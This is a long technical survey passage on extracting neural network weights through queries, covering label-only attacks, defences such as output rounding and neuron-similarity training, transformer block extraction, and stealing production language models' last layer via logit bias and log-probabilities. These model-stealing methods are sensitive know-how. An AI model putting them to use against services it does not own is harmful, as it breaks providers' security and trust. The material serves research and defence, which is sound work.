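The parametric ReLU, or PReLU, still has a sharp bend. It returns z for positive z and s·z for negative z, with a slope s learned separately for each neuron. The attacker can find critical points and directions much as before, but the signs are harder to recover because the earlier methods rely on neurons that output zero when z is negative, and a PReLU neuron outputs s·z instead.

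Chen and colleagues recover the sign and s together. One of their methods does this by comparing the linear formulas on the two sides of a boundary. If the upper neuron in the example network had s = 0.5, it would contribute 3 × (1, −2) to the slope on one side and 1.5 × (1, −2) on the other. The ratio of these contributions gives s. Chen and colleagues assume that s is between 0 and 1, so the larger contribution must be on the positive side. They ran their attacks from start to finish on a single processor core, against several networks trained on either random data or handwritten digits. They also found that methods based on differences across a boundary, including the original attack, don't work on highly expansive networks, where hidden layers are much wider than the layers that feed them. They left this as an open problem.

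Leaky ReLU is similar but uses the same fixed s for every neuron. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions* (Qi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) studies it along with several other functions. Leaky ReLU might make deep layers easier to attack, because information still gets through when a neuron's input is negative. In the largest artificial network that Biswas and colleagues tested, they recovered 51 to 57 neurons of the deepest hidden layer with leaky ReLU and none with ReLU. The advantage didn't appear in every architecture or layer. Their program could read the target's gradients, hidden values and true weights, so the experiment compares the two functions but doesn't show what an outsider could recover.

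Smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU, which are common in language models, lack the sharp bends that create critical points in ReLU networks. But they are almost linear far from zero: GELU(3) is about 2.996 and GELU(−3) is about −0.004, close to ReLU's 3 and 0. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*, Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) compare neighbouring zones where the network is nearly linear. Instead of relying on sharp bends, they use higher derivatives, which measure how the slope changes. Their attack recovers weights and biases for GELU, SiLU, SELU, sigmoid and other functions that become nearly linear outside a narrow range. For several of these functions, they found directions easier to recover than with ReLU.

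The signs remain a separate problem for some smooth activation functions. GELU and SiLU both satisfy σ(z) = σ(−z) + z, as ReLU does, so reversing a neuron's sign changes its output only by a linear function, which the rest of the network may be able to absorb. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) credits Asselineau and colleagues with a formal analysis of this ambiguity.

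Another approach measures the curvature of the output directly. For a smooth network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼσ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) plus a constant, the matrix of second derivatives is

H(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ″(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) wⱼwⱼᵀ

Only the coefficients of the matrices wⱼwⱼᵀ change from one input to the next, so an attacker who measures H at many inputs can look for the directions wⱼ that all the measurements share. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) uses this shared structure to find the directions of first-layer weights in one part of a transformer.

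Hiding a network's activation function doesn't prevent these attacks either. Asselineau and colleagues showed that an attacker can identify the function from the outputs.

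## Recovering weights from limited outputs, and networks built to resist it

The preceding attacks need exact logits, which an owner can withhold by rounding them or returning only a hard label. According to *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024), several of the papers presenting those attacks describe hard labels as a defence. Other researchers have since recovered small trained networks from labels alone, using billions of queries.

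### What a label still reveals

At most critical points, the label is the same on both sides, for example "dog". The attacker can see only the decision boundary, where the "dog" and "car" logits are equal and the label changes from one to the other. This boundary is flat as long as no neuron switches, because both logits are then linear. It usually bends where a neuron switches, so an attacker who follows it can find the critical points that lie on it.

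Suppose a network has three inputs, so its decision boundary is a surface made of flat pieces. The attacker can use the network's labels to find each piece's normal, the direction perpendicular to it. Starting at a point on the surface, the attacker takes a step of 0.01 in x₁, then searches for the distance in x₂ that leads back to the surface. If that distance is 0.03, the normal's first entry is −3 times its second. Repeating this with x₃ in place of x₂ gives the whole normal except its length.

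Suppose a neuron in the first hidden layer causes a bend in the decision boundary, and the pieces on either side have normals (1, 0, 0) and (3, −1, 1). An attacker with logits would subtract the first from the second to get the neuron's direction, (2, −1, 1). An attacker with only labels can't do this, because the lengths of the normals are unknown. The normal (6, −2, 2) describes the same piece as (3, −1, 1), but subtracting (1, 0, 0) from it gives (5, −2, 2), a different direction.

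The attacker does know the line where the two pieces meet. It runs in the direction (0, 1, 1), perpendicular to both normals, and lies in the plane where the neuron switches. Any plane containing the line would fit, so the attacker needs another bend caused by the same neuron. If the normals at that bend are (0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1), the pieces meet along (1, 0, −2). Only multiples of (2, −1, 1) are perpendicular to both lines, so this is the neuron's direction.

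Some information about a network can't be recovered from its labels alone. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, point out that multiplying all the logits by the same positive number, or adding the same linear function of the input to each of them, leaves every label unchanged. A functionally equivalent copy in this setting is therefore one that gives the same labels, though its scores may differ. For example, doubling the logits 2, 1 and −1 from the earlier example raises the score for "dog" from 0.705 to 0.879. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't affect the scores, so if nothing else is missing, the attacker lacks only one number, the overall scale. The attacker also can't recover a neuron that never affects the shape of the decision boundary.

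### The 2024 attack

The first label-only attack of this kind took exponential time to find the neurons' signs, and its authors tested it on networks with at most four hidden neurons. Later in 2024, Carlini and colleagues described an attack whose queries and running time, they argued, grow only polynomially:

1. The attacker picks two inputs with different labels and repeatedly halves the distance between them until they close in on a point of the decision boundary.
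2. From there the attacker moves in a straight line along the boundary until the line leaves it, which means that the boundary has bent.
3. The attacker measures the normals on both sides of the bend.
4. After collecting many bends, the attacker tests which ones belong to the same neuron and combines them to find its direction.
5. The attacker determines each neuron's sign, uses the recovered layer to calculate the next layer's inputs, and starts again from step 4.

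To find a neuron's sign, the attacker walks along the decision boundary away from a bend on each side and measures the distance to the next bend caused by a neuron in a later layer. Later neurons tend to change faster on the active side, for the same reason as the output does in the neuron wiggle, so the shorter walk is probably on that side. In the third hidden layer of Carlini and colleagues' test network, later neurons changed faster on the active side at 82% of the points tested for an average neuron and 59% for the hardest one. They took a majority vote over at least 1,000 bends for each neuron in that layer.

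The test network classifies small photographs and has 3,072 inputs, 832 hidden neurons in four layers and 935,370 parameters. The attack recovered every sign and most weights to at least 18 bits of precision. Recovering the directions took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine with graphics processors, and recovering the signs took about 8.5 hours.

This tested the method's parts, and an outsider with access only to labels could not have done it. The researchers calculated the normals from the network's own gradients and assumed that all earlier layers had been recovered perfectly. The running time excludes grouping the bends, which would have taken weeks because it required comparing about a million of them with one another. The researchers did not report the total number of queries.

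They later added a demonstration that used only labels, on a network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Ito and colleagues advise caution about this result because the network was never trained. Its designers made the weights in each hidden layer orthogonal and adjusted the biases so that every neuron was active for about half of the inputs. Both choices make the signs much easier to find.

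### Whether the number of queries is polynomial

The attack needs at least two bends from every neuron, so every neuron must switch on or off somewhere among the inputs the attacker searches. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* argues that this becomes unrealistic in deep networks. The paper tested networks with 20 layers of 256 neurons, trained to recognise digits and clothing, on random inputs drawn from a bell curve. The lowest probability of a neuron being on in each layer fell exponentially with depth, and so did the lowest probability of a neuron being off.

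The number of bends found for a neuron was roughly proportional to 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the neuron is on for a random input. The formula gives the probability that the neuron is on for one of two random inputs and off for the other. For a neuron that is off on one input in a million, that probability is about two in a million. If the rarest state becomes ten times rarer every few layers, the number of queries the attacker needs grows tenfold over the same layers.

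A neuron that is always off doesn't affect the recovery, because it contributes nothing to later layers. One that is always on affects every later layer, and an attacker who can't find it has to treat its output as zero. The researchers left out one such neuron from the ninth layer and tried to recover the tenth. The error in the recovered directions shrank at first as they used more bends, then levelled off. Wider networks had smaller errors, but an attacker can't choose the width of the target.

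They also found a workaround, which they call cross-layer extraction. A neuron that is always on never uses the flat part of its ReLU, so it acts as a linear function that the attacker can merge into the next layer. Suppose h = ReLU(x₁ + 5) is always on and feeds into k = ReLU(3h − 1). Then k = ReLU(3x₁ + 14), and the bends caused by k reveal this combined formula. The attacker's copy is wrong only on inputs that turn h off, which by assumption almost never occur.

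The disagreement is therefore about one step of the 2024 attack. Carlini and colleagues considered such neurons rare, and their network had only four hidden layers. The exponential growth was measured in much deeper networks, with inputs from one distribution. It shows that random search can become impractical, but doesn't rule out a cleverer search or a different attack. No one yet knows how well cross-layer extraction works in a complete attack on a network that deep.

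### Faster grouping and a complete attack

*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, August 2026) removed much of the computation needed for grouping bends by neuron. To compare two bends, the 2024 attack takes a large set of vectors, about two for each input of the layer, and checks how many dimensions they span. One of the new tests needs only four vectors, the two normals from each bend. Some combination of the two normals at a bend gives the neuron's direction. If both bends belong to the same neuron, the two pairs share this direction, so the four vectors span three dimensions instead of four.

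The other test is even faster. It estimates the neuron's direction from each bend separately and checks whether two estimates are nearly parallel. Grouping 2,000 bends this way took about a minute, compared with an estimated 847 hours for the 2024 method.

Chen and colleagues used only labels to attack a network with four hidden layers of 64 neurons each. They recovered the directions of all the neurons in the first two layers and of 26 in the third. They also recovered both convolutional layers of a LeNet-5 network with max pooling, where bends from different positions in the image could all help find the shared kernel. On the large architecture that Carlini and colleagues had used, they recovered the whole first layer and 238 of the 256 neurons in the second, but they needed the network's gradients to find the bends.

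Ito and colleagues completed an attack on trained networks in September 2026 using only labels. Their main advance was finding signs from the bends already collected, without further queries. On the side where a neuron is on, the decision boundary's normal includes a contribution from the neuron's direction, so it tends to be closer to that direction, or its opposite, than the normal on the other side is. In the three-input example, the neuron's direction (2, −1, 1) is closer to the normal (3, −1, 1) than to (1, 0, 0) at one bend, and closer to (2, 0, 1) than to (0, 1, 0) at the other. Both bends suggest that the neuron is on where the closer normal applies. Deeper layers require a correction, because the earlier layers stretch some directions more than others.

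The comparison used a digit network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons. Both methods were given exact directions and earlier layers, and used 50 bends per neuron. In the last four hidden layers, the new method got 506 of 510 signs right, and the walking method got 337.

The complete attack also had to rule out false neurons. In deeper layers, several bends can lie on the same flat piece of the decision boundary, and the attacker may mistake that piece for the place where a neuron switches. Ito and colleagues rejected a candidate if its direction kept matching one of the measured normals. They also used cross-layer extraction to find unreachable weights, which the comparable attack on exact outputs had left out.

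| Attack | Network | Labels only? | What was recovered | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues (2024) | Photographs; hidden layers of 256, 256, 256 and 64 | No | Directions and signs of all 832 neurons, given the earlier layers | Not reported |
| Chen and colleagues | Digits; four hidden layers of 64 | Yes | Directions of 154 of 256 neurons | Up to 4.9 billion per layer |
| Chen and colleagues | LeNet-5 with max pooling | Yes | Both convolutional layers | 2.1 billion |
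| Ito and colleagues | Digits or clothing; four hidden layers of 16 | Yes | All neurons except those almost never on | 5.3 billion |
| Ito and colleagues | Digits or clothing; six hidden layers of 16 | Yes | All neurons except those almost never on | 106 billion |

The four copies made by Ito and colleagues gave the same label as their targets on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random noise inputs. These figures don't show how well the copies classify real digits or clothes. None of the four networks had a neuron that was always on, which suggests that such neurons may be uncommon in networks of this depth.

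The number of queries is the main obstacle to using the attack. The networks with six hidden layers have only about 14,000 weights, but the attacker sent roughly 7.5 million queries for each one. At a thousand queries a second, the whole attack would take more than three years, even without the limits that commercial services impose. Nearly all the queries went into collecting bends. Each bend took about 265,000 queries because the attacker has to measure two normals with 784 entries each, and every entry requires its own search. The attack also assumes that the target accepts any numerical input and calculates with high precision.

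### Rounding the outputs

Some users need probabilities as well as labels, and a model's owner can round the probabilities before returning them. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) tested rounding against an early attack that found a model's parameters by solving equations. Rounding to two or three decimal places weakened the attack, but the attack still did far better than training a copy on labels alone.

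Even very fine rounding completely stops the attack that Carlini and colleagues published in 2020. In *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja rounded each output to the nearest multiple of 2⁻³¹, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. This changed the outputs by about one part in ten billion on average, with no observable loss of usefulness.

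The attack failed because it uses very small steps. In the earlier worked example, a step of 10⁻¹⁰ would produce a bend of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, smaller than the gap between two rounded values. But a step of 0.001 would produce a bend of 0.003, which rounding changes by less than one part in a million. Noman and colleagues adapted the attack to use longer steps and recovered networks despite the rounding.

A longer step may cross another neuron's boundary, so Abad and colleagues tried making each step as long as possible without crossing one. At low precision, this could make the results worse because their test for crossings became unreliable. An owner can therefore make recovery harder by rounding scores more coarsely, though this also makes them less informative. Returning only hard labels, the extreme case, makes recovering a small network much harder but doesn't prevent it.

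### Training neurons to resemble one another

Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, proposed changing the network itself. If two neurons always switched together, an attacker who measured the bend would get a mixture of their weights. The owner therefore adds a penalty to the loss during training:

total loss = task loss + λ × (sum of squared differences between the weights of chosen pairs of neurons)

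The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Protecting only the first hidden layer may be enough, since existing attacks recover the layers in order. The finished network runs as fast as before, but it may be less accurate because the penalty makes paired neurons more alike. The more alike two neurons are, the less the second one adds to what the layer can compute. The owner can limit the loss of accuracy by lowering λ or choosing fewer pairs. Existing attacks failed to extract the protected networks within 48 hours.

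In November 2026, Wu, Liu and colleagues showed in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* that the attacks had failed for a different reason. They made about 1.6 million small test steps around critical points in six networks that Kurian and Aysu had released. None of the steps up to about 3 × 10⁻⁵ in size crossed the boundaries of two first-layer neurons. Similar neurons still switch at slightly different inputs, so a small enough step separates them.

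The old attack went wrong later, when it grouped measurements by neuron. It matched two vectors if enough of their entries agreed after rescaling, and with 784 inputs, ten were enough. For example, (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 2, 3, −4) could pass as the same neuron under this kind of rule because three entries agree. Training neurons to be similar produces many such partial matches, and a single false match merges two whole groups. Wu and colleagues examined the groups in four protected networks and found that every first-layer neuron had been falsely matched with another.

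Wu and colleagues replaced this rule with one that finds the single factor best fitting all the entries, then checks how much difference remains and whether the biases fit the same factor. For the two vectors above, even the best factor leaves at least 99% of the original length unexplained. With this change, the attack recovered all of the protected layer's neurons, up to sign, where before it had recovered none. The relative errors were at most 2 × 10⁻⁷, and the attack needed 27 to 200 critical points per network.

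These were small digit-recognition networks with first layers of 8 to 64 neurons. The experiment stopped after the first layer, but that was the protected layer. Making the neurons even more alike wouldn't necessarily strengthen the defence, because an attacker can reproduce the combined effect of neurons with identical weights and biases, the twins described earlier, without telling them apart.

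### Whether recovery can be provably hard

Even when some defences fail, cryptography provides a way to build networks that no efficient attacker can copy, provided some widely believed assumptions are true. It uses a pseudorandom function, which takes a secret key and a string of bits and returns one bit. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly, but without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish it from a function whose outputs were each set by a coin toss, even if the algorithm can choose the inputs.

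A ReLU network can compute a pseudorandom function because it can imitate logic gates. If a and b are bits, ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 only when both are 1, which makes it an AND gate, and 1 − a is a NOT gate. These gates are enough to build any circuit, including one that computes a pseudorandom function with its key written into the weights. If an attacker could use queries to make a copy that predicts the network's answers to new inputs, the copy would distinguish the function from a random one, whose answers to new inputs can't be predicted. This would contradict the assumption that the function is pseudorandom.

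This argument has a gap, because an attacker can also send 0.5 to a network designed for 0 and 1. The gates might then produce values that reveal the key. Chen, Gollakota, Klivans and Meka (2022) closed the gap in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*. In their construction, the early layers convert each number to a bit. If a number is too close to the dividing line to convert cleanly, the network subtracts a penalty large enough to make the final output zero. An attacker who sends arbitrary numbers learns no more than one who sends only bits.

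"Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks" shows that if shallow circuits can compute pseudorandom functions, no efficient algorithm can use queries to learn every ReLU network of a certain fixed depth, even approximately on typical inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The condition follows from standard assumptions about the hardness of certain lattice problems, but nobody has proved that pseudorandom functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. The two hidden layers in the title refer to a separate result, for a learner who sees random examples and can't choose the inputs.

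Choosing the inputs makes shallow networks much easier to learn. *Efficiently Learning One Hidden Layer ReLU Networks From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that approximates any network with one hidden layer, whatever its weights, on Gaussian inputs. *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2023) gives a method that recovers such networks exactly, barring certain coincidences in the weights. The method also works for many networks with two hidden layers, including most of those whose first hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the second hidden layer.

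| Hidden layers | What the learner can do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One | Choose inputs | Efficient approximation for all weights; exact recovery for almost all |
| Two | Choose inputs | Efficient exact recovery for many networks |
| Two | See random examples only | No efficient algorithm for all networks, under cryptographic assumptions |
| A larger fixed number | Choose inputs | No efficient algorithm for all networks, under cryptographic assumptions |

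The hardness results are about the worst case. They rule out an algorithm that recovers every network of a given depth, but an algorithm that fails on the specially built networks could still recover every network used in practice. The specially built networks are also useless as classifiers, because changing one bit of the input gives an unrelated answer, and a classifier has to give similar pictures the same label.

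Ordinary training from examples wouldn't produce these networks either, because training is an efficient algorithm. If it could learn to predict a pseudorandom function's new outputs from examples, it would break the function. Trained networks therefore lack this source of difficulty, though they may still be hard to recover for other reasons. The evidence that they can be recovered comes from experiments, and all the complete recoveries are of small networks.

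An owner could try to protect a useful classifier by adding a pseudorandom function, multiplied by 0.001, to one of its logits. No efficient attacker could reproduce that logit exactly. But an attacker who accepts an error of 0.001 can ignore the addition, and it would probably hinder the search for the other weights no more than rounding does. A larger addition would hide more but would start to change the classifier's answers.

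## What has been recovered from transformers and commercial language models

Researchers can recover the weights of an attention layer, and of one complete transformer block, if they can feed it any numbers and read its numerical output. Customers of a commercial language model can do neither. Researchers have recovered only the last layer of commercial models and a few facts about their design.

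### Attention with a single head

To recover a single attention head that outputs one number at the last token x_N, the attacker must find the matrix W, which gives the scores xᵢᵀWx_N, and the vector v, which gives the values xᵢ·v. Bhattamishra and colleagues recover both from inputs of only one or two tokens.

If the input is a single token x, that token gets all the attention whatever W is, so the output is x·v. Suppose each token is a list of two numbers. The attacker sends (1, 0) and gets 2, then sends (0, 1) and gets 1, so v = (2, 1).

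With two tokens, softmax reduces to the sigmoid function, so the first token's share of the attention is σ(s₁ − s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the tokens' scores and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). The attacker sends (2, 0) followed by (1, 0). The output is the average of their values, 4 and 2, weighted by attention. If the output is 3.462, the first token's share is (3.462 − 2)/(4 − 2) = 0.731. Inverting the sigmoid gives s₁ − s₂ = ln(0.731/0.269) = 1. The two tokens differ by (1, 0) and the last token is (1, 0), so this score difference is the top left entry of W.

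Each further query gives another entry. With d numbers per token, the attacker needs d queries for v and d² for W, or 16,512 queries when d = 128. If an entry of v is zero, two tokens that differ only in that entry have the same value, so the output doesn't reveal their shares. The attacker then also changes an entry where v isn't zero and subtracts its known effect. When W is the product of narrow query and key matrices with r columns, the number of queries grows only in proportion to rd.

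Bhattamishra and colleagues find this simplicity surprising, because a ReLU network with one hidden layer looks similar but is much harder to learn. A formula inverts the sigmoid everywhere, so the attacker doesn't have to search for places where the output bends.

Where the sigmoid is nearly flat, a small rounding error in a share becomes a large error in the score difference. For example, shares of 0.9999 and 0.99999 correspond to score differences of 9.2 and 11.5. The attacker therefore has to choose tokens that keep the shares away from 0 and 1. Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions on the weights, a polynomial number of queries is still enough when the outputs are slightly wrong.

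### Several heads

The output of a layer with several heads is the sum of the heads' outputs, so the attacker has to separate each head's contribution. Kim and Kim do this by repeating a token. They send one token q + tu, where they choose the vectors q and u and the number t, followed by m copies of q. The first token's share in a given head is r/(m + r), where r depends on that head's W. Suppose r is 1 in one head and 3 in another. Going from one copy of q to two lowers the first token's share from 1/2 to 1/3 in the head where r is 1, and from 3/4 to 3/5 in the head where r is 3. Because the shares fall at different rates, a layer's outputs for 2H values of m, where H is the number of heads, are enough to work out every head's r and contribution.

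These results come in no particular order, so the attacker must also work out which results from different queries belong to the same head. Suppose direction u gives two heads scores of 1 and 3, and another direction gives them 2 and 5. The attacker then queries the sum of the two directions and gets 5 and 6. Since 3 + 2 = 5 and 1 + 5 = 6, the scores 3 and 2 belong to one head and 1 and 5 to the other. The opposite pairing would have given 3 and 8.

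The whole method takes 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries. For eight heads and d = 128, that is 524,273 queries, or about four for each entry of the W matrices. The proof assumes exact outputs, and Kim and Kim's implementation calculated with many more digits than a 64-bit number has.

In a transformer, a feed-forward network processes the output of the attention layer. If it is a ReLU network without biases, an attacker can remove the ReLUs by sending every sequence twice, once with all its numbers negated, and subtracting the two answers. Each attention score is computed by multiplying two tokens, so negating both leaves the score unchanged, while the attention output changes sign. The subtraction then removes the ReLUs because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. This doesn't work if the network has biases. For example, with z = 3 and a bias of 1, the difference is ReLU(4) − ReLU(−2) = 4 instead of 3.

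### Feed-forward blocks from trained models

Many current language models use a different kind of feed-forward network, in which each hidden unit computes SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where g and u are separate weight vectors. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, recovered such blocks from trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models.

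The attacker finds candidates for the direction of g from the curvature of the output, then sends each input x along with −x, which solves the sign problem that SiLU causes in ordinary networks. Suppose g·x = 2 and u·x = 3. The unit gives 5.285 for x and 0.715 for −x, which add up to 6. If g had the opposite sign, the unit would give −0.715 and −5.285, which add up to −6. The difference between the two outputs is 4.57 in both cases, so the attacker can first use differences to find the lengths and the other weights, then use sums to find the signs.

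With high-precision arithmetic, the recovered blocks' outputs had median errors below 1%, and below 0.001% for six Qwen layers. With number formats that real models use, the median errors were between 0.3% and 4.6%, and no recovered block matched every stored weight. The Llama test covered only 256 of the block's input coordinates, and the Qwen tests covered 128 of the block's output rows.

Shi and Fu sent their inputs directly to the block, which no customer of a language model can do. In a working model, earlier layers compute the block's input and later layers transform its output. Shi and Fu say that working out a block's responses from the model's final outputs is an unsolved problem.

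### A complete transformer block

Zheng, Chen and Dong (3 December 2026) recovered attention and a feed-forward network together in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*. Their target was also harder to recover because a normalisation step (RMSNorm) before each part rescales its input to a standard size, and a residual connection adds each part's input to its output.

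The attacker knows the architecture, including all the sizes and the type of feed-forward network. They can send any sequence of real-valued vectors up to a certain length, and they see the complete output vector at the last token. The block has no position encoding. The attack recovers the combined matrices that determine the function, since the outputs can't reveal how each one splits into factors. It has four stages:

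1. The attacker finds the sum of all the heads' value matrices. They send several copies of a vector followed by zeros, so that the last token is zero. Every score is then zero, and each head divides its attention equally. If two of eight tokens are copies of the vector, attention returns a quarter of what it would return for the vector alone. As the number of copies grows, the attention output grows with it, but normalisation keeps the feed-forward network's input almost constant. The change in the block's output therefore reveals the effect of attention.
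2. The attacker sends single tokens. Each head gives the token its whole attention, so the attacker can use the sum from stage 1 to calculate what enters the feed-forward network, and can subtract the residual to find what comes out. They fit a wider network to these pairs, merge duplicate neurons and discard the spare ones, much as Martinelli and colleagues did with wider students.
3. The attacker uses the recovered feed-forward network to work back from the block's output to the attention output. One answer may be consistent with several attention outputs, so they query each sequence and its negative and solve for both answers together. Specially arranged sequences then separate the heads.
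4. The attacker adjusts all the recovered weights together until they reproduce the block's outputs as closely as possible.

The second stage avoids the tiny steps of earlier attacks on ReLU networks, so it also works on low-precision targets.

Zheng and colleagues tested blocks with between 2,128 and 1,049,088 parameters, and all 72 runs succeeded. The output errors below are the largest across all runs. The neuron errors are for the largest block with a ReLU network.

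| Target's number format | Approximate digits | Largest relative output error | Worst error in a neuron or output bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 16 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 32-bit | 7 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 3 | 0.11% | 1.2% |
| 16-bit (BF16) | 2 | 0.82% | 3.1% |

For the largest blocks, the attack needed only 0.26 to 0.47 queries per parameter. It can use fewer queries than there are parameters because each query returns 256 numbers. The attack on the million-parameter block used as few as 268,088 queries, which returned about 65 numbers per parameter.

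These results show that low precision is not a general defence for a block that an attacker can query directly. But the targets had random, untrained weights. The attack relies on telling neurons apart and observing each one switch, and training can make neurons or heads resemble one another or leave some neurons almost always off. Zheng and colleagues leave larger blocks from trained models, position encodings and several connected blocks to future work.

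They also describe a concurrent attack from November 2026, by Lin and colleagues, on transformers with several layers and rotary position encoding. The attack separates the layers by rescaling the inputs. Its targets were small artificial models that computed with 128-bit numbers, and the attacker saw the final vectors at every token.

### What a commercial model accepts and returns

All these attackers work under conditions that a commercial language model doesn't offer:

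| | Attack on a complete block | Commercial language model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Any vectors of real numbers, up to a size limit | Tokens from a fixed vocabulary |
| Output | A full vector at the last token | Text, sometimes with a few log-probabilities |
| Layers between input and output | One block | Many blocks |
| Architecture | Known | Often secret |

The restriction on inputs rules out most of the methods described so far. A model converts each token into a fixed vector, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an attacker can choose from only 100,000 vectors at each position. They can't add 0.001 to one entry and measure the effect. They also can't negate a whole sequence or end it with a vector of zeros, unless the vocabulary contains suitable tokens.

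Outputs are also much less informative. A language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, but a customer usually sees only the token the model picked. Some services also return log-probabilities for the most likely tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested the models available through OpenRouter, which gives access to many providers. Of the 710 endpoints that responded, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities, for 5 to 20 tokens depending on the provider.

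Access to intermediate results makes recovery far easier. Some cryptographic protocols let a customer use a model without revealing their input to the model's owner. Nonlinear steps are slow in such protocols, so some designs give the customer the intermediate values from these steps in shuffled order. In *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the values back in order and recovered the weights of two small language models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2, with small errors, using queries that cost about one dollar.

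### The last layer of production models

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered weights from models OpenAI was selling. Their attack starts from the output instead of the input, so it works even though they could send only tokens.

The last layer of a language model multiplies a hidden vector h by a matrix W to get the logits, z = Wh. This W is unrelated to the attention matrix. The hidden vector is much shorter than the vector of logits. In Llama-7B, h has 4,096 entries and z has 32,000, one for each token in the vocabulary. The logits therefore can't vary independently, and the number of dimensions they span across many prompts reveals the length of h.

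Consider a model with four tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers:

```
W =  1   0
     0   1
     1   1
     2  -1
```

Three prompts might produce these results:

| Hidden vector | Logits |
|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| (5, 0) | (5, 0, 5, 10) |

The attacker sees only the logits. The bottom list is twice the middle list minus the top one, and the list from any further prompt would also be a combination of the top two. Only two lists are independent, so the hidden size is 2. In general, the attacker collects more lists than the hidden size could be and calculates the rank of the resulting matrix, which is the number of independent lists.

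Because of rounding, real lists never combine exactly. The attacker therefore calculates the matrix's singular values, which measure how much the lists vary in each independent direction, and looks for a sudden drop. Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models and got the hidden size right to within one for all but GPT-2 Small. For that model they found 757 instead of 768, and further analysis showed that its hidden vectors use only 757 dimensions.

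The same lists also give W, up to an unknown invertible matrix. If the attacker writes the top two lists as the columns of a matrix, the result equals WG:

```
1   3       1   0
2   1   =   0   1   ×   1   3
3   4       1   1       2   1
0   5       2  -1
```

The columns of G are the two hidden vectors. The attacker doesn't know G, but can use WG as the last layer of a copy if the rest of the copy produces G⁻¹h instead of h. The matrices of an attention head have the same kind of freedom. For Llama-7B, W has about 131 million entries and G about 17 million, so the attacker learns most of the information in W. But W contains only about 2% of the model's weights.

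OpenAI's service returned only the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a number of their choice, called a logit bias, to the logits of chosen tokens. The attacker can use the bias to push any four tokens into the top five, alongside the token that was originally the most likely, which serves as a reference. All five log-probabilities include the same constant from softmax, so subtracting one from another removes it. If a token with a bias of 20 ends up 7 above the reference, its logit was originally 13 below. Repeating this four tokens at a time gives every logit relative to the reference.

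| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had approved the experiments and confirmed that all five sizes were correct. It also compared the recovered last layers of ada and babbage with the real ones and found them nearly identical after allowing for G. Carlini and colleagues didn't try to recover the last layers of the other three models because they wanted to protect the weights, and they deleted the data they had collected.

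Hiding the log-probabilities would not have stopped the attack. An attacker who sees only the output token can raise another token's bias until the model outputs that one instead, which reveals the gap between their logits. The best version of this method needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when log-probabilities are available. All versions of the attack depend on the logit bias, however. OpenAI and Google, whose PaLM-2 model was also vulnerable, changed their services after Carlini and colleagues warned them.

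An owner can also disguise the hidden size by adding extra columns to W and multiplying them by random noise. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden size of 1,024 instead of 768, with little effect on its predictions.

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer below, because the earlier layers aren't linear. They suggested finding G by using the fact that owners often store weights in only 4 or 8 bits each. Probably only one choice of G turns the recovered matrix into numbers that fit such a format. Finding it is NP-hard in general, though it may be easier for particular models.

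### What narrower interfaces still reveal

Log-probabilities also reveal the number format in which a model computes its logits. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues) uses the fact that each log-probability is a logit minus a constant shared by all the logits. For example, a model whose format stores only multiples of 0.25 might compute the logits 2.25, 1.5 and −0.75, which give log-probabilities of −0.42, −1.17 and −3.42. Adding 2.67 to each turns all three back into multiples of 0.25. With a finer format, probably no constant would do this for every value, especially with 20 of them.

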